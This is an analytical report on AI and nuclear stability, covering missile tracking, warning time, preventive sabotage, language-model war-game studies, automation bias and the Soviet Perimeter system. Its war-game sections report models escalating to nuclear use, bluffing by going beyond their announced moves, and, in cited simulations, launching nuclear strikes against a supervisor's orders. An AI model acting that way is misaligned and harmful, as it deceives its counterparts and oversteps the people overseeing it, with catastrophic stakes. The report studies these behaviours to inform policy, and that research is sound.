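Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate by putting some of their weapons where an enemy cannot easily find them. Britain relies entirely on submarines, while China and Russia use both submarines and missiles carried on trucks. If AI helps a rival find these weapons, the rival could destroy more of them in a first strike and face less retaliation. The country that owns them might lose them if it waits, so both sides have more reason to attack first.

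*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, concludes that the United States and others have a growing ability to attack even mobile nuclear forces. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software could learn to recognise missile trucks from the many photographs of them on parade in Beijing, then look for them in the images analysts haven't studied.

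The speed of the search matters because the trucks move. An hour after the last sighting, a truck that drives at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to 60 kilometres away. After ten minutes, it could be at most 10 kilometres away, so the circle it could be in is 36 times smaller. If one warhead can destroy a truck anywhere within 3 kilometres, covering the larger circle would take about 400 warheads and the smaller one about 11, ignoring roads, hills and overlapping blasts. Most public studies assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area in this way.

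Defenders can make mobile missiles harder to find by driving them faster, since a truck that goes twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Crews can also move at night or under cloud, hide in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build decoys. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that other scholars have vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they assume that states will operate their launchers badly. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, studied radar satellites and found that cheap countermeasures, some already available, would probably keep mobile missiles safe.

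An attacker with enough warheads may not need continuous tracking. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles continuously, but concluded that their survival was still not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large.

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint sounds with magnetic readings from a steel hull and satellite images of the slight wake on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) adds that satellites using laser light could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and that underwater drones could follow them.

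Winter-Levy doubts that this would work across an ocean. Most underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. A navy would need enormous numbers of them, some in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A defender could also confuse the search by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

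Even very good tracking may fall short of what a disarming strike requires. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt is independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying them all is 60 per cent. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker would also have to rely on a plan that nobody could test against the real targets.

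Missile defence might stop a few surviving missiles. AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data that rivals try to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that an American system would cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

Specialists disagree about whether a first strike would have to destroy every enemy weapon to be tempting. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long put more value on limiting the damage, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. If leaders take that view, AI makes a first strike more tempting well before it can find every weapon.

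Nuclear rivals already worry that their missiles and submarines could be found. Su and colleagues cite a 2018 study from Tsinghua University in Beijing that reported growing Chinese and Russian concern that the United States would learn to track mobile launchers. They also cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that argued for road-mobile American missiles in case new technology exposed American submarines. Such precautions carry risks, because missile trucks have more accidents when they move faster, and a state that fears for its command system may let lower-ranking officers order a launch. The Arms Control Association thinks that land-based launchers may become vulnerable before submarines do. A state that relied on such launchers might respond by putting more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning.

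Conventional weapons can raise the same fear. *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War*, a 2017 article in The Strategy Bridge, warns that destroying nuclear missiles with conventional weapons may be more tempting than destroying them with nuclear weapons because it may look safer. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones, some with AI guidance, damaged Russian warning radars and strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which shows that such attacks need not escalate. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Moscow would have had more reason to fear that a first strike was coming if a nuclear-armed rival had hit the same radars.

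### Time to decide

Faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. On Blair's timetable, the President has about seven minutes. If software saved two minutes in assessing the warning and two in preparing the briefing, the President would have about 11, since the missiles would take just as long to arrive. Leaders gain this time only if the military passes it on to them instead of using it to launch sooner.

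Most of the concern is about events before a launch. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement and that commanders may receive menus of options that omit more creative solutions. The Strategy Bridge article notes that the slow arrival of information used to slow crises. In the Cuban missile crisis, American analysts needed hours or days to develop and deliver photographs of Soviet missiles. If each side could watch the other's launchers continuously, a truck leaving its base might prompt an immediate response, which would prompt more trucks to move.

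In May 2025, during its conflict with Pakistan, India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition. According to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. This figure comes from one side in the conflict. The warning was short mainly because the missile was fast and the distance was small, which would have been the same without AI. Su and colleagues think the experience gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. Software might produce an assessment within 30 seconds, but nobody would have time to check it.

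Better warning can also encourage states to rely on it. Launch on warning is practical only for a state with good sensors, and China is building a network of radars and satellites that could support it. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, has said that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Su and colleagues find no direct evidence that AI is behind these changes. But if AI makes warning more trustworthy, some governments may adopt a launch posture they previously thought too risky.

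### Acting before a rival gets ahead

A state may also fear an attack that its rival cannot yet carry out. Strategists call a strike against an imminent attack pre-emptive and a strike against a future threat preventive. Fearon's other main explanation for war between rational states applies to preventive strikes. A state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a weaker rival may prefer to act now.

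Suppose a state thinks there is a probability q that its rival will develop AI that makes a disarming strike possible, and that this would cost the state L. Acting now costs C, including any retaliation, and has a probability s of preventing the danger. Acting looks cheaper when

**C < s × q × L**

With L = 100 and s = 0.5, a war that brings losses of 60 is never worth starting, because the expected benefit cannot exceed 50. Sabotage that brings losses of 10 looks worthwhile once q passes 20 per cent. Sabotage therefore becomes tempting long before war does, at least for a government that expects the sabotage to stay limited.

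In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to build deterrence on this temptation. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect a state that tried to dominate others with it to face sabotage from its rivals, and call the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

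*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage is credible because advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, its chip supply depends on a few fragile links, and security at most AI laboratories is lax. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on a ladder of increasingly severe responses and on ways to inspect each other's projects, so that rivals do not jump straight to an attack.

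Iskander Rehman and colleagues, and separately David Abecassis, argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. They reason that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer a state towards slower and less dangerous methods, and that protecting a project from sabotage would take money and time. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would delay a project, but a weaker argument that it would deter a state from pursuing one.

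Abecassis also suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. Rehman and colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but think any race to superintelligence would create it, even without their proposals. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems. Their plan therefore depends on rivals treating sabotage as a limited step, even when it hits computers that also serve the military.

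Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Delaney argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. States can cut their command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile by other means would probably leave dozens of weapons usable.

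Pimpale expects the danger by the mid-2030s, and his argument does not depend on superintelligence. He thinks disarming strikes have been impractical mainly because of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend more than the attacker and can't keep up. If AI reduced the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford the satellites, drones and interceptors that a first strike would need.

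Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is incomplete. At two American rocket companies he examined, research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and office functions such as finance and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI made all of this free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, citing a satellite navigation part that sells for over $100,000 but contains perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of components. He also expects larger savings in defence work, where paperwork and security rules add to the cost.

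Rivals would see thousands of new satellites and interceptors and have time to respond. Winter-Levy is more concerned about software that finds missiles in data a state already collects, because a rival might not know the software existed. The rival could lose the protection of its hidden forces without noticing, or believe it had lost that protection when it had not.

States' beliefs about AI may therefore matter before the technology does. The article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that the risks states take in adding AI to nuclear roles depend on both technological progress and their beliefs about it. Pimpale expects that, even before a disarming strike is possible, worried governments will build more weapons, shorten their decision times and target their rivals' AI and chip industries. Lalwani advises officials to be careful with talk of racing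 to build a wonder weapon, since a rival may believe it.

### How AI could make a first strike less tempting

In the Bayes example, if the sensor gives no warning during a crisis, the chance of an attack falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A leader with a reliable warning system can learn that a rival is not attacking, which Soviet intelligence officers had no good way to establish in 1983. Both sides gain, because a state with good evidence that it is not under attack is less likely to attack by mistake.

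AI can also help states hide their nuclear forces. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued that AI could make military deception good enough to offset improvements in surveillance. AI could plan less predictable routes for missile trucks or design more convincing decoys. Russia and China generally keep their submarines closer to home and could use networks of underwater sensors to protect them.

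Better communications may do the most to reduce the pressure to launch early, since part of that pressure exists because the command system is vulnerable. Software that detects intrusions and reroutes messages around damaged links would make an order more likely to get through after an attack. States already prepare for such damage with duplicate networks and bunkers as deep as 700 metres. Leaders who trust these arrangements can wait longer before deciding whether to launch.

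Rivals may not find all of these improvements reassuring. A more reliable link to a state's own submarines does little to help it find a rival's, but satellites and software that detect missile launches may also help it track a rival's missile trucks. A rival that sees the satellites cannot easily tell how the state uses their data.

Governments would also have to change their plans to get the full benefit. A state with dependable communications and forces that could survive an attack could stop preparing to launch on warning, but Su and colleagues find that nuclear powers with launch-on-warning postures seem to be growing more committed to them.

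## What experiments show about AI advice in nuclear crises

Leaders in a crisis may soon get some of their advice from language models. Whether that makes war more likely depends on what the models recommend and how people respond. Researchers have tested the models' choices by having them play national leaders in simulated crises, and people's responses by measuring how readily they change a judgement when a computer disagrees with them.

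### The King's College London war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army and a leader the prompts described as unpredictable. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

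The menu had 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight were concessions, one was a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. The models read a description of each action but did not see Payne's scores, which run from −95 to 1,000. A strike on a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon scores 450.

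Press reports gave the study's best-known figure, 95 per cent, two meanings. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one tactical detonation in 20 of the 21 games. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the figure to threats. According to the paper, both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95 per cent of games, and what Payne calls tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95 per cent. The second figure is the share of games in which either side took at least one action that scored 450 or more.

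That count includes more than its label suggests, because two of the options above 450 are threats: targeting major cities while demanding surrender (850) and a final warning (950). A game could therefore qualify without a nuclear explosion, and Payne reports that models made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The share also depends heavily on whether one counts players or decisions. Of the 42 players, 32 (76 per cent) crossed the line. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or more before a game's last turn. Even if both players had also crossed the line on the last turn of every game, the total would be only 70 of 658 decisions, or about 11 per cent.

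Only in the game between GPT-5.2 and itself, which ran for 40 turns, did neither side go beyond nuclear signalling. The next table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | 450 or above | 850 or above | All-out attack (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages represent three all-out attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two were accidents. To imitate the confusion of war, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, and it told only the side whose action it had changed. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the game turned both into attacks on cities. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur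 by accident*, points out that both games ended there, so they do not show how GPT-5.2 would have reacted to the mistake.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The closest they came to conceding was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions, including alerts. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), give this figure as the rate for nuclear use. For actions of 450 or more, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 4 cases out of 28 in another.

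The rules help explain these results. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A player could also win with an all-out nuclear attack unless its rival launched one on the same turn. Payne compares this structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If real nuclear rivals are in a stag hunt, where each prefers peace to a successful first strike, the game's incentives were unrealistic.

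Some of the prompts pushed in the same direction. One warned each model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". This sets both the chance of an attack and the first-strike advantage very high in the formula for when a frightened state attacks, so a model that strikes is following the logic it was given. Claude still opened one such game by returning to pre-crisis positions, reasoning that acting on doubtful intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent.

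Payne's more troubling finding is that GPT-5.2 escalated further when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached 450 only 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it reached 450 every time and won six of eight games. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it justified a nuclear strike by saying that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious.

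The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, including one in which defeat meant the overthrow of the government. Payne suspects that training against harmful answers gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation instead of a firm limit, but he cannot check this from outside OpenAI. The sample is also small, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

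### What other tests of language models found

The first such studies used models that are now old. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations in scenarios with invasions and cyberattacks. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had both language models and national security experts play a game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

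The models Payne tested were better strategists. They compared a rival's actions with its announcements, and they bluffed. Claude's actions mostly matched its announcements at low levels of conflict, but in 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious moves it went further than it had announced. Better reasoning did not make the models more restrained, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar result from simulations by Xu and colleagues, in which models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

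Models appear to escalate less when they are not trying to win a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers across all eight models.

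In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nuclear use alone stayed below 2 per cent for every model, and Claude never chose it. The fair comparison is with the share of decisions in Payne's games (at most about 11 per cent), not the share of games (95 per cent). GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a change of models cannot explain the whole difference.

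The benchmark's most worrying result is how often models contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; for DeepSeek, the share was 42 per cent. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Greater consistency did not always mean more caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often.

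The answers also depended on which state the model advised. Across all the models, the share of nuclear options averaged 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. No human experts answered the questions, so the benchmark cannot show whether the models are more warlike than people.

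Models may also give unhelpful advice about arms control. When asked whether to cooperate with an agreement, GLM advised against it 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 69 per cent. But when Jensen and colleagues repeated some of these questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original options had not allowed.

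*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, offers another possible reason why results differ. It describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players that set their own goals. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons after League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

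League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so their games may differ from Payne's in more than the goal. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the menu separately. Other researchers blame the models' training texts, which contain far more about threats and deterrence than about compromise. League and Dawson saw signs that training can matter too. In their games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened before.

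Payne's rules almost always produced a winner. By contrast, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations that most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Nuclear use, when it occurred, was usually limited.

### Why a person who approves may not be in control

A dangerous recommendation does no harm if the person who receives it recognises and rejects it. People may fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. This bias can lead someone to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is right.

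Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received a suggestion and could then change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, with the same wording, and a control group received none. The adviser could be right or wrong, and could seem more or less reliable. People who knew least about AI were slightly too suspicious of it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew most.

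Military training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to the bias, but the experiment could not establish that their training was the reason. They were also volunteers filling in a survey that typically took 12 minutes. Neither experiment involved a language model or a nuclear crisis.

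Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This could matter for missile warning, because a system might work well for years before its first serious mistake.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of a US Army Patriot air defence battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They received no identification signal from the aircraft and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were too broad. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported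 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

This was a failure of supervision, not of modern AI, since the Patriot ran on rules that programmers had written. People decided to fire at the Tornado, but their information about the aircraft came from the same system that had misidentified it. A person who approves an action controls it only if they have some information from another source, time to use it, and a real option to refuse or choose another action.

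Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 assessments. An officer with enough time and a separate source of information might catch 45 of them, leaving five. An officer with one minute and only the system's own display might catch five, leaving 45. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the second lets through nine times as many mistakes. Suspicion can also cause mistakes. If the first officer also rejected 4 per cent of the 950 correct assessments, that would add 38 mistakes, and the total of 43 would be hardly better than the second officer's 45.

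The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made that opposite mistake in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information.

A president may be even further from the evidence than a Patriot crew. If an assessment drafted with a language model reached the President's advisers, as Shanahan fears, every official who passed it on would have approved it, perhaps without any of them checking the original reports. A president has about seven minutes on Blair's timetable for a missile attack, whereas Kennedy and his advisers had time for 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis.

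### Objections to the experiments

The prompts in the war games are not military doctrine. As far as anyone knows, no nuclear power has told its software that whoever strikes first will dominate, and a working system would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Payne's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a real system would recommend nuclear use. But real systems also need goals, and League and Dawson's result suggests that even an ordinary instruction to prevail in a dispute could change the advice, so a government would have to test the exact version it meant to use.

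Results also change with the language of the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) fixed nine rounds of an escalating conflict, let models choose only the last move, and varied only the prompt's language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than when they reasoned in English. This counts against any claim that a particular model is inherently hawkish or dovish. It is also strong evidence that the models are unreliable, since two aides could describe the same crisis to the same model in different languages and get opposite recommendations without either making a mistake.

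Another complaint is that the models have nothing at stake. People who play war games don't risk their lives either, and League and Dawson think that such games push human players towards action. A human player might be much more careful in a real crisis, but there is less reason to expect this of a language model, which would have no more to lose than in a game. It might still behave differently in a real crisis. Touchent found that several models would choose moves in a game but refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A refusal might be safer than a recommendation, but military customers could ask for a version that does not refuse.

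The strongest objection to relying on these war games is that no state is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. As Payne writes, "no one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT". The war games are therefore poor evidence that AI will start a nuclear war by itself, but better evidence about decision support, which armed forces already use in conventional war. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on an AI targeting system called Maven in the war against Iran, and senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them. If two nuclear powers fought a conventional war with such systems, the software's advice could influence which targets they hit, and so how threatened each side felt, well before anyone asked a president about nuclear weapons.

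## Whether nuclear-armed states share an interest in restraint

The experiments suggest that AI advice can harm whoever relies on it. That gives every nuclear power its own reason for caution, but not necessarily a reason to make an agreement with its rivals. An agreement helps only if each side gains more from the other's restraint than it loses by restraining itself, or if neither dares to hold back without some sign that the other will too.

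To compare cases, suppose a piece of military software causes extra mistakes that do the state harm E. It also gives the state an advantage, usually speed or knowledge, worth V₁ if the rival does not adopt such software and V₂ if the rival does. V₂ is often larger because a state needs speed more when its rival is fast.

- If E is greater than V₁ and V₂, the state should hold back whatever its rival does.
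- If E lies between V₁ and V₂, the state should hold back only if it expects its rival to. This is a stag hunt if both sides like mutual restraint best.
- If E is smaller than V₁ and V₂, the state gains by going ahead whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma if both would be better off without the software. If not, they have no shared interest in a limit.

With V₁ = 3 and V₂ = 8, states always hold back if E is 10, face a stag hunt if E is 5, and always go ahead if E is 2. Better testing lowers E, so the same software can move from one group to another as it improves.

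The tables below rank the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with the state's rank before its rival's. The rankings are this report's own and do not come from any government or published study.

### Authority to launch

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps people in charge** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **State automates** | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |

A state does better by keeping people in charge of launch decisions, whether or not its rival automates. Software with authority to launch could start a nuclear war by mistake, and its only benefit is faster or more certain retaliation, which a state with missile submarines at sea largely has already. The state is also worse off if its rival automates, because the rival's accidental launch would land on its territory, but it gains nothing by automating in response.

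American officials seem to have seen it this way. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021, while at the White House, he suggested that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. He recalls Pentagon staff replying, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?"

If each side would keep people in charge anyway, a mutual promise to do so doesn't change their plans. It may still reassure a state that is unsure of its rival's preferences, and it gives officials something to cite against colleagues who later want to automate. The reassurance is limited because a state with a secret automatic system would probably make the same promise, so rivals would learn more from a refusal than from an acceptance.

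All of this assumes that the state could still retaliate after losing its leaders. The Soviet Union was not sure that it could.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order a response. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the period, gave this account in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). The Soviets responded with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand.

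Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends part of the missile unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow. This switches the system on.
2. Equipment at the station checks for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in contact with the general staff.
3. If it detects both, it composes a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
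4. Command rockets take off automatically and broadcast the order to the missile fields during a flight of about 30 minutes.
5. The nuclear missiles fire without any action by their local crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked what looked like two ordinary Soviet missile tests 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket that relayed the order to launch the second.

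Witnesses disagree about whether a person had to act after step 1. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in a 1992 interview that nobody needed to push a button because light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that another general in the study, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviet Union had explored an automatic trigger but stopped work because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the trigger had entered service.

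Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, gave a third version. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, he said the system was not fully automatic and would try to contact the leadership after detecting an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 Wired article that drew on Yarynich, says the last step falls to one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) likewise describes Perimeter as a way to transfer authority to a lower-level official. Blair mentions a small team at the radio station, but says its members only carried out mechanical procedures.

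The accounts that describe Perimeter as in service agree that senior officers must first switch it on and would do so only in a crisis. When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was not on.

Perimeter may have made an early launch less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Yarynich telling Wired that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who was sure the country could retaliate even after his death would have less reason to act on an uncertain warning.

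In the earlier example, with F = 60, B = 100 and M = 80, the threshold for striking was 75 per cent. If assured retaliation makes waiting less harmful and lowers B to 90, the threshold rises to 86 per cent. The rival should also become more cautious if it knows about the system, since it now faces certain retaliation. If its F rises from 60 to 90 and its other losses stay at 100 and 80, its threshold rises from 75 to 82 per cent. A secret Perimeter could calm leaders in Moscow, but it would not deter leaders in Washington because they would not know it existed.

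Even with the extra security that Perimeter provided, the Soviet Union kept the option of launching on warning. Korobushin told his interviewer that the control system's main objective was to launch as soon as satellites and radars detected an attack. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. Sending the order took 13 seconds and readying the missiles took 60, so if leaders took ten minutes to decide, less than three minutes would be left. Podvig (1994), writing from Moscow, attributed the importance of launch on warning in both countries to the vulnerability of their command systems. Perimeter eased that problem for the Soviet Union.

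The main danger of Perimeter is that it could falsely detect a successful decapitation strike. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly detect a nuclear attack and a 1 in 50 chance that communications fail. The chance of both is 1 in 50,000 if the two are independent, but 1 in 2,000 if whatever causes the false detection also cuts communications half the time. A single accidental nuclear explosion near the command bunker might cause both. Blair thought the actual risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

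States can also prepare for decapitation without a machine, but doing so carries risks too. According to Blair, American commanders had standing authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. British submarines carry "letters of last resort", the prime minister's instructions to the commander if the government no longer exists. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended use more likely, even if neither side crosses a declared red line. A British captain who opens a letter after the country's destruction poses much less of this risk than an officer with authority to fire during a confused conventional war.

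Perimeter therefore limits what the launch-authority table can show. A state that expects to lose its leaders and its chance to retaliate may prefer automation whatever its rival does. A rival's promise to keep humans in control would do little to change that preference, because the state fears missiles that could reach its leaders in a few minutes, not the rival's automation. Limits on those missiles might do more.

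### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that the United States may need an automatic system too. They say stealthy cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons are shrinking the time a President has to detect an attack, decide and send an order. They expect the President to have six minutes at most.

Their system would go further than Perimeter, which had only one response even in its fully automatic version. The President would approve a set of responses in advance, and AI would then detect an attack, judge which response fitted it and direct the launch.

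Lowther and McGiffin consider three alternatives to using AI. The United States could invest in forces that survive a surprise attack, such as ICBMs on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they had equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin see drawbacks in all three, but they do not insist on the AI option. They concede that AI has failed many times and that a system for nuclear war could not learn by repetition, as a program can when it plays the board game Go.

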